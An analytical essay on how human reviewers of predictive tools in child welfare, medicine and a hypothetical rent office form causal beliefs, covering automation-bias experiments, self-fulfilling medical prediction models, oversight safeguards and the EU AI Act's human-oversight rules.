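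Allegheny's workers overrode their tool more often than Polish counsellors did, although needing a supervisor's approval seems a bigger obstacle than having to write a justification. They turned away a third of the cases that required this approval. The difference may be due to what an override requires of the agency. Turning away a family in Allegheny saved an investigation, and the agency had more referrals than it could investigate. A Polish counsellor who moved someone out of the third group made more work for herself, and the job centre often had no programme to offer that person. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received such help.

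Training affects what reviewers think an override is for. Under the Polish handbook, counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers. This encouraged them to look for people cheating the system and gave them no reason to look for mistakes in the scoring. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish tool, lists professional factors alongside policy, organisation and technology as influences on how well staff can oversee it.

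De-Arteaga and colleagues think that learning to read the records before they had a score may have helped Allegheny's workers, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also suggest that an explanation beside the score could have exposed the fault, or could have persuaded workers not to open the records at all. An agency could compare staff hired before and after its tool arrived by giving both groups the planted-error test described earlier, with some correctly calculated but misleading scores included.

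## Hospitals and clinics

Doctors are better placed than most reviewers to notice when a prediction suggests something false about causes. They have studied how diseases develop and what treatments do. They can order a blood test or scan that the tool did not use, and they often find out within days how the patient fared. Randomized trials have also measured the effects of many treatments, so a doctor's belief about a drug may rest on better evidence than a judge's belief about detention.

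Doctors usually consult a risk score because they want to change the risk. If the treatment works, the predicted outcome doesn't happen. An oncologist who withholds radiotherapy, like a judge who detains a defendant, never learns what would have happened otherwise. Some doctors never find out whether their diagnosis was right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most of the chest conditions radiologists look for have no definitive test.

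### What treatment a risk score assumes

A doctor can't use a risk score to decide on treatment without knowing what treatment the score assumes. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes "causal blind spots" in the usual ways of building medical prediction models. Developers may include treatment as an input, restrict the data to patients who did or did not receive it, or ignore treatment.

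PREDICT estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next five years. It was built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, and its inputs include treatment. For a certain woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it estimates a risk of 11%. If her doctor changes only the medication entry, to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. The drugs are very unlikely to cause the extra risk. Van Geloven and colleagues think that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, both led doctors to prescribe the drugs and raised these patients' risk. Few doctors would stop the medication because of this result, since they know what it does, but a similar result could more easily mislead them about a treatment they know less well.

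A study of more than 17 million adults in the UK, using the OpenSAFELY data platform, produced a model in which current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. The model's developers warned against interpreting it causally. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first interpreted it causally anyway, and France almost excluded smokers from its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

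The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. It therefore compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same respiratory illnesses, which hid any harm that smoking does by causing those illnesses. Something other than smoking must also have made the non-smokers ill, perhaps a genetic weakness that makes covid-19 more dangerous too. This is one of the few documented cases in which people making real decisions appear to have taken a causal belief from a prediction model, although the account does not show how much the model influenced them.

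A different problem arises when a model's data include only patients who received the treatment. A systematic review cited by van Geloven and colleagues found 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients on ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model may accurately predict that a patient has a 40% chance of surviving with ECMO. The doctor also needs to know the patient's chance without it, which the model can't estimate because its data include no untreated patients.

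QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, illustrates the third approach. It estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, but its developers ignored statins and other treatments that people started during those years. Suppose, using invented figures, that patients of a certain kind have an 11% risk without statins and an 8% risk with them, and that half of them started statins soon after the study began. The model's estimate would be 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 8% = 9.5%. A doctor who prescribes statins only above 10% will not prescribe them to such a patient, although his risk without them is 11%. Like the scores of the pneumonia patients with asthma, his score is low partly because similar patients were treated, and the doctor has now withheld that treatment from him.

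Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to produce "predictions under interventions" instead, such as one risk if the patient starts statins and another if he does not. Randomized trials can supply these directly, but trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary medical records need data on why doctors gave a treatment and methods that separate its effect from those reasons, however many records they have and however flexible their models are.

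An assessor can test whether doctors overlook this by giving them a score of 9.5% and asking what the risk would be if the patient never took a statin. A doctor who answers "9.5%" has mistaken a forecast that reflects past care for a forecast without treatment.

### How an accurate model can harm patients

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by whether it stays accurate once doctors use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can pass this test and still harm patients.

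In one example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but the side effects are severe and experts advise treating fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts survival at six months from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital is now withholding radiotherapy from the patients it helped and giving it to patients it doesn't help.

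The paper gives no figures for this example, so these are invented to show how the model's accuracy changes. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% in the first group and makes no difference in the second.

| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
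| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |

When a model uses a single yes-or-no feature, its AUC is the average of two shares, which here are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast-growing ones. The AUC is (80/120 + 60/80) / 2 = 0.71 under the old policy and (80/100 + 80/100) / 2 = 0.80 under the new one. Twenty more people have died within six months, yet the model appears to have improved, because withholding treatment has made survivors easier to distinguish from those who died.

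A model can also become less accurate because it helped patients. Suppose a model labels 100 people high-risk and 100 low-risk, and that without treatment 40 of the high-risk people and 10 of the low-risk people would have heart attacks. A hospital that had treated nobody starts treating the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 20. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A manager who looked only at accuracy might withdraw a model that had helped prevent 20 heart attacks.

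In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But the hospital might then retrain the model on recent patients. The new version would predict 20%, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it did not change who got treated, or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect.

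Seeing outcomes might not correct a doctor's beliefs. A doctor who joins the hospital after the change sees four out of five patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. She could reasonably conclude that nothing helps them, and each new death would seem to confirm it. To find out whether radiotherapy helps, she would need evidence from patients who received it, such as a trial, older records or another hospital's results.

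The proof covers a simple case in which the model has one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and everybody then follows the model's threshold. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models of this kind at a range of ordinary treatment effects, some with an AUC that rose by more than 0.1. They did not study a real hospital or account for the reviewer. An oncologist who knows that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy could object to the new policy on the first day, but would have to have learned this from somewhere other than the model.

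### Clinicians given wrong advice

Most experiments with clinicians have tested whether they notice a wrong diagnosis, which is simpler than testing what they believe about treatment. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They judged two cases alone, then six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

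| Help the clinicians had | Accuracy compared with working alone (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by about 2 points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations should have made the errors easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

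It is more likely that the clinicians did not look closely at the highlighted areas, or did not understand what the highlighting meant, than that they came to believe thin bones cause respiratory failure. If so, the experiment is evidence of automation bias, not of clinicians adopting the tool's causal theory. The result still weakens the case for relying on explanations to expose a tool's false theory, because a false reason that sounds medically plausible would be harder to notice than bone density.

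In another experiment, the AI's predictions helped but explanations added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always worked in that order, so some of the first increase may have come from practice.

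Experience offers some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans from 20 patients with and without AI marks. Some marks were false alarms on harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how often readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false alarm |
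|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers did as well as the experts without the tool, but false alarms led them to change their minds much more often. A test of unaided skill would not have revealed this difference. Each group had 30 readings, though, so the result depends on a few people.

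In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience gave radiologists much less protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study's 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

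These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. They compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap is the benefit of a correct suggestion. They do not show how well the radiologists would have read the 12 misleading cases without a suggestion. The aneurysm study compared readings with and without the tool, so it is the better guide to how much a false alarm changes a reading, despite its small size.

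Language models can add a written argument to their advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent and confident language increases automation bias, but the studies it identified did not test this directly. Trials have begun to compare forms of advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to work without advice or with one of three kinds: a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The trial mainly measured accuracy, and a survey afterwards asked about matters such as the physicians' experience and how helpful they found the advice. To find out whether the reasoning had changed what physicians believed about the causes of disease, researchers would also have to take the advice away and ask them about those causes.

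*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, comes closer because it scored each trainee's diagnosis separately from her recommendation for what to do next. The scores could therefore show that a trainee accepted a wrong label from the model but still recommended the right follow-up, or the reverse. The study counted an answer as automation bias when it matched the model's wrong suggestion. Some trainees would have given the same wrong answer without the model, so an assessor who uses this method should subtract the rate at which unaided trainees make that mistake.

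All of these clinicians worked on past or invented cases. They could not examine the patient, phone a colleague or wait a day to see how the case developed, and their mistakes could not harm anyone. In practice, clinicians have more ways to catch a mistake, but also more interruptions.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues measured how radiologists weighed an AI's predictions against their own readings, which makes their experiment more informative than the others about how clinicians use a prediction. They recruited 227 professional radiologists and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the image either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some read the same cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured accuracy by how close a reading was to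 the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to those predictions, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy, reducing their average distance from the specialists' view by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

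Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined the two with this equation:

log-odds of final belief = d × log-odds of own reading + b × evidence from the AI

The odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The model that best fitted the data had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. That model also assumed that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues described in theory.

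Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI also says 40% because it picked up the same faint shadow. She has learned nothing and should stay at 40%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, it seems to support the condition because it is twice the usual rate. Her odds start at 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Giving the AI full weight multiplies them by 0.67/0.25 = 2.67, where 0.25 is the odds at the usual 20% rate. This raises her odds to 1.78, a probability of 64%. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and her own reading full weight, she ends up at about 46%.

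Giving the AI too little weight therefore limits the damage from double counting. A hospital that simply told its radiologists to trust the AI more could make their readings worse in cases like this one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

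Results also varied around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. The errors concern what is visible in an X-ray, not what would happen if someone treated the patient. A radiologist who counts the same shadow twice as evidence may still have sound beliefs about what causes pneumonia and how to cure it.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

A doctor can also get worse at a task because she has stopped practising it without help. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of doctors who look for adenomas, colon growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that four Polish centres began using such systems routinely in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19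 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after that date, between September 2021 and March 2022.

| Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Detection in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall remained in an analysis that also adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

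The study was observational, and Scimex notes that its authors acknowledge the limits of that design. The patients before and after were different people and were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas. The study also had no comparison centres that continued without AI, which could have shown whether detection fell there too.

The third row of the table gives some reason to take this objection seriously. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Trials have generally found that AI increases detection, so the rate should have risen unless the doctors had lost much skill or the patients had changed. However, the difference is small enough to be chance. After AI was introduced, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, but that comparison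 measures how much AI helped at the time, not whether earlier use had eroded anyone's skill.

Another figure is also evidence against a general loss of skill. The Hospitalist reports that among patients with at least one detected adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. If they had become worse at noticing adenomas in general, that average would normally have fallen as well. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill, but it does not establish that AI caused one.

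Even if AI did cause the fall in adenoma detection, the doctors' causal beliefs may not have changed. They could be as sure as ever that removing an adenoma helps prevent cancer, but look less carefully when the AI has marked nothing on the screen. A doctor whose beliefs had changed might see an unmarked adenoma and leave it in place because, after months with the tool, she had come to believe that unmarked growths are harmless. If she did not record what she saw, detection rates would not distinguish her from a doctor who had missed the adenoma.

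A hospital could use recorded colonoscopies, with the AI's marks removed, to test whether doctors who have used the system have lost skill or changed their beliefs about which growths cause harm. Doctors who have and have not used the system would point out every growth they see and say what they would expect to happen to the patient if nobody removed it. If those who have used it miss more growths but give the same answers about the ones they find, they have lost skill. If they find as many but expect less harm from the kinds that the AI tends to leave unmarked, they have probably taken that belief from the tool, and more practice at spotting growths would not correct it.

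## Safeguards that keep a reviewer's judgement independent

A designer can protect a reviewer's judgement at several points, from the choice of what the tool predicts to what reviewers are told after they have decided. In an invented example, a city office helps tenants who are behind on their rent. Its tool estimates the risk that a court will order a household's eviction within six months. A caseworker then decides whether the household gets intensive support: a grant and someone to negotiate with the landlord.

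### Predict the effect of each action

The office could replace the single risk estimate with two, one with support and one without. Suppose support would lower one household's risk from 25% to 10%, but another's only from 60% to 57%, because its landlord is selling the building. A single risk score ranks the second household higher, although support would reduce the first household's risk by five times as much. Van Geloven and colleagues want this kind of estimate for medicine and call it "predictions under interventions".

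Without a randomized trial, developers have to estimate the two risks from ordinary records. They then have to assume that:

- the records include everything that affected both who got support and who lost their home;
- households of every kind sometimes got support and sometimes did not;
- support meant the same thing then as it does now, and helping one household did not change another's risk.

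The records are often incomplete. Suppose courts evict 10% of tenants who return calls promptly and 30% of those who don't, whether or not they get support. If past caseworkers supported only the tenants who returned calls promptly, and nobody recorded the calls, support will appear to cut the risk of eviction by 20 percentage points even though it has no effect.

The case for this safeguard rests on reasoning, since none of the studies described here tested whether reviewers who see a risk for each action have better causal beliefs or catch more errors. A wrong estimate for an action could also do more damage than a wrong risk score, because it is an explicit causal claim that reviewers have been told to believe.

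### Describe past treatment, the target and the missing causes

If the office can't estimate effects, it can at least tell caseworkers what the score leaves out. A short card beside the score might read:

- The score forecasts a court order. It does not count tenants who leave before the hearing.
- In the training records, 70% of families with children got a grant, compared with 20% of single adults. Families score low partly because of those grants.
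- The tool has no information about rent increases or the landlord's plans.

The best argument for the card comes from Nyberg and colleagues' simulated clinic, where a careful reviewer could make the wrong choice because of a wrong belief about past treatment. In the worked example, only a large mistake about past treatment led to the wrong choice, which suggests that approximate figures may be enough.

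Experiments have tested much vaguer messages. Vicente and Matute gave 175 students the tissue-classification task with one of three introductions to the AI. The table shows how often each group misjudged the samples that the AI mislabelled.

| What students read about the AI | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
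| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

Vicente and Matute's result mainly supports giving reviewers an error rate. They recommend emphasising errors over accuracy, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other, and the differences after the AI was switched off could be chance. A line on the card about grants to families would tell a caseworker which scores to doubt, which an error rate doesn't, but the card is untested. The agency would also have to do some research into its own history to write the card, and caseworkers may stop reading it after the first week.

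### Record a judgement before the advice appears

Asking the reviewer to decide first should make her form her own reasons, and it leaves a record of them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other "cognitive forcing functions", prompts that interrupt a quick decision and push people to think. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them, but it failed to recognise that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the advice only after making their own decision, after waiting 30 seconds, or if they clicked a button.

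| | Advice at once | Thinking-first prompts | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

People who saw the prompts were better at resisting wrong advice, but they still caught far fewer errors than people who had no AI, and their overall accuracy did not improve. The effects of the three prompts did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

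Participants found the versions with prompts more complex, and the people who liked and trusted a system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. An agency that chooses the design its staff prefer could therefore choose the wrong one. The prompts seemed to help people who enjoy effortful thinking more. When the AI was wrong, the prompts raised this group's rate of fully correct answers, which had to include the best replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11%. The rise among other people, from 3% to 6%, could be chance, but both groups got much better at identifying the right ingredient to remove.

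Reviewers who first judge a case correctly on their own can still switch to a wrong answer after seeing an AI's mistaken assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness testimony, with an AI that was wrong in one case out of three. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But when the first group then saw the assessment and could revise their verdict, only 43% ended up right, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34% at the same step. Judging first also lowered accuracy in the two cases where the AI was right. In those cases, 35% of those who judged without the assessment got both right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen it.

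Experts also revise their first judgements after seeing an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made a baseline assessment moved about halfway to the AI's advice on average, and further under time pressure. This can be sensible when the advice is good. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who diagnosed first ended up agreeing with the AI more than six doctors who used it throughout, and the six were no less accurate. Three of the six were junior doctors, so the order of work may not explain the difference.

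On this evidence, deciding first is more valuable for the record it produces than for its effect on the final decision. Whenever a caseworker replaces her own decision with the tool's, the office could send the file to a second caseworker who hasn't seen the score. It should also record how confident she was in her first decision, which takes one click. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 27 people and found that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). A switch by a confident caseworker is therefore unusual and worth reviewing.

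Explanations shown with the advice can also influence a reviewer's judgement. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that people who saw standard feature attributions tended to move closer to the model's answer, while those who saw no explanation stayed closer to their own initial answer.

### Show advice only when it is likely to help

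If reviewers are often right without the tool, showing them every score can needlessly mislead them. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an earlier pretrial experiment in which people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release. In 66% of cases, their first prediction was already at least as accurate as the algorithm's.

Noti and Chen trained a second model to decide when to show the algorithm's prediction. The model used the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate to predict which estimate would be closer to the outcome. They tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. Accuracy is the average of 1 − error², so a 30% risk estimate for a defendant who later breaks the terms scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. In the other columns, any estimate above 30% counts as "high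 risk".

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Accuracy | Compliant defendants rated high-risk | Violators rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after their own | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |

Selective advice gave the best accuracy of these four approaches, by a small margin over constant advice, and people saw the prediction in only 37% of cases. With selective advice, people wrongly rated far fewer compliant defendants as high-risk, but they missed half of the violators. A court that worries most about violent crime by released defendants might prefer constant advice.

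The participants who always saw the algorithm's prediction also began to imitate it. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero for anyone. People working alone predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw the algorithm's prediction every time almost stopped predicting zero, even in the estimates they made before seeing it, while those who received selective advice still did so 11% of the time. Noti and Chen warn that repeated exposure may lead reviewers to adopt an algorithm's biases and weaknesses. Their experiment, like the carry-over experiments, measured predictions rather than beliefs about causes.

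Selective advice is hard to set up. The second model, which decides when to advise, needs past cases with known outcomes. Noti and Chen had them because every defendant in their data had been released, but a court has no such outcomes for people it keeps in jail. Reviewers may also learn to read silence as approval of their first answer, but the second model was wrong about whether to advise in a quarter of cases.

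### Supply causal information

An agency could also correct reviewers' false theories by giving them true ones. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested diagrams that used arrows marked plus or minus to show what raises or lowers an outcome. Participants advised an imaginary person with or without a diagram.

| Decision | Right without diagram | Right with diagram |
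|---|---|---|
| How a student can avoid gaining weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| How a man can control his diabetes (participants without the disease) | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| The same (participants with type 2 diabetes) | 8 of 13 | 5 of 10 |

A correct diagram helped people who were new to the subject of diabetes, but hurt people's accuracy about weight, which nearly everyone has experience of. A further experiment found both results again, and the diagram also made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes. The groups with diabetes were tiny, so their drop in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People could read the diagrams, since they correctly answered about 80% of questions about made-up machines and aliens. Zheng and colleagues think people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe.

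Reviewers know their subject, so this finding suggests caution about giving them a diagram. But each result rests on one multiple-choice question, and the weight diagram contained little that most adults don't know. It mainly led more people to recommend a short walk every weekend, perhaps because a list of true causes makes the weak ones look worth acting on. Experienced staff might benefit more from information they don't already have about how the agency treated past cases. The office could test such information on closed cases before using it, and should give the size of each effect along with its direction.

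These experiments come closer to measuring causal beliefs than the others in this section, because participants chose what to change to reach a goal. Researchers have tested one other safeguard this way, the note about correlation in Tešić and Hahn's salary experiment.

### Keep some cases unaided and return the outcomes

Deciding some cases without the score gives reviewers practice and lets the agency see how they judge on their own. But in Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw the prediction in about a third of cases, chosen at random, were less accurate than those who always saw it, though their own first estimates were less like the algorithm's.

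Withholding advice can also change how people respond to later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Those two were chosen at random, although participants had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. In the last two decisions, participants who rated their own financial skill highly accepted the AI's advice 53.3% of the time if it had withheld advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with earlier withholding and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

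All the advice in that study was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. With a flawed tool, the same effect would make the most confident reviewers easier to mislead. An agency should tell reviewers that the unaided cases are chosen at random, so that they don't take a visible score as a sign of a high-confidence prediction. Nobody in the study was told this, so its effect is unknown.

Reviewers also need to learn what happened to the people they assessed. Noti and Chen's participants never learned the defendants' outcomes, and their only feedback was the algorithm's answers. Their first estimates moved towards the algorithm's but hardly became more accurate.

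Caseworkers, like judges, see only what followed the decision they made, so single outcomes can mislead them. It is better to show them outcomes for groups of similar cases that received different decisions. If the office has too few places for everyone who might benefit, it can allocate some of them by lottery, which makes the comparison fair.

### What the tests have measured

| Safeguard | Tested on causal beliefs? | Tested on accuracy or reliance? |
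|---|---|---|
| Risk under each action | No | No |
| Card on past treatment, target and missing causes | In simulation only | Only general error warnings |
| Judgement before advice | No | Yes, with mixed results |
| Selective advice | No | Yes |
| Causal diagrams | Partly, through choices of what to change | Yes |
| Random unaided cases | No | Yes, within single sessions |
| Returned outcomes | No | No |

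The entries cover the studies described here, almost all of which used volunteers for an hour or less.

### A review plan for 5,000 cases a year

Suppose the rent office has 20 caseworkers who each handle 250 households a year. The tool recommends support for households above a certain score. The most worrying implication of its scores is that families with children are fairly safe, which is true only while they keep getting grants.

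Before the launch, all 20 caseworkers fill in the belief questionnaire. They also review 40 closed files with the tool's advice attached. In ten of these the advice is wrong, five times because of a clerical error and five times because the tool gave a low score to a family that needed support. The office then divides the first year's cases:

| Caseworkers | Cases | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Four, chosen by lot | 1,000 | No tool all year |
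| The other 16 | 400 | No score; chance picks one case in ten |
| The other 16 | 3,600 | Score and card, after a recorded decision |

In every case, the caseworker first enters a decision, her confidence and a reason from the file. The 16 caseworkers who use the tool learn only afterwards whether they will see a score, so any first decision may be final. The screen shows no feature attributions. If a caseworker switches to the tool's recommendation, a colleague who hasn't seen the score reads the file. If first decisions differ from the tool's in 20% of the 3,600 cases and caseworkers switch in half of those, colleagues will do 360 second readings, or about seven a week.

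Each year the office also takes 600 households for whom support and ordinary help seem equally reasonable, and uses a lottery to choose half of them for support. Twice a year, caseworkers see how many households in each group were evicted by court order.

After twelve months everyone repeats the questionnaire and reviews 40 new files of the same kind. The office agrees in advance what it will do:

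| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Tool users catch at least 20 points fewer of the family errors, but as many clerical ones | Hide scores for families with children and retrain staff on the effect of past grants |
| They catch at least 20 points fewer of both | Reduce caseloads and double the unaided share |
| Their estimate of evictions among 100 unsupported families falls by 5 more than the comparison group's | Interview them about their reasons and repeat the error test early |
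| Evictions are at least 5 points higher with the score than in unaided cases | Switch the score off and investigate |
| After two years, the lottery shows that support prevents fewer than 2 evictions per 100 households | Review whether a high score should lead to support at all |

The threshold is 20 points because the 16 tool users together see only 80 errors of each kind per round, so chance could move a catch rate by about 15 points. The four caseworkers without the tool together see 20 of each kind, which is enough for a rough check that the new files are no harder. If courts evict about 20% of households, the margin of error is roughly 4 points for the comparison of aided and unaided cases and 4.5 points for the lottery after two years. Because of these margins, the last response is a review rather than an automatic end to support.

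At 15 minutes a file, the two rounds of testing take 400 hours of staff time. The office may also struggle to keep four caseworkers away from the tool after the first year. It could replace them with new recruits, who would work without the score for their first six months.

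## What the law requires of human review

Under the plan above, the rent office would check whether its caseworkers got their beliefs about eviction from the tool. The main legal rules on human review do not expressly require such a check. They concern whether a suitable person reviewed the decision, understood the tool's limits and was free to reject its advice. A reviewer who got her causal beliefs from the tool can meet most of these requirements by reading the file, giving reasons and sometimes disagreeing with the tool's advice.

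### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for courts, law enforcement, employment and credit. An agency can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. A questionnaire that staff score by hand would probably fall outside the Act, because it is not an AI system.

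Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
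- correctly interpret its output;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

A doctor who has learned from a pneumonia model that asthmatic patients do well may know about automation bias and therefore open every chart. She may also have overridden the score several times and know how to switch the system off. But she misinterprets its output if she mistakes a low risk under intensive care for a low risk without it. The duties on interpretation and limitations therefore give an assessor the best legal grounds for testing causal beliefs.

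How far those grounds extend is uncertain. Article 14 requires the provider to make correct interpretation possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", but does not expressly require proof that reviewers interpret the output correctly. The only aid to interpretation it gives as an example is "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. Tešić and Hahn found that counterfactual explanations can mislead people about causes, so a provider that adds them to comply with Article 14 could make reviewers' causal beliefs less accurate.

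Awareness of automation bias is also a low standard, because people in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments often followed an AI even when they knew it made mistakes.

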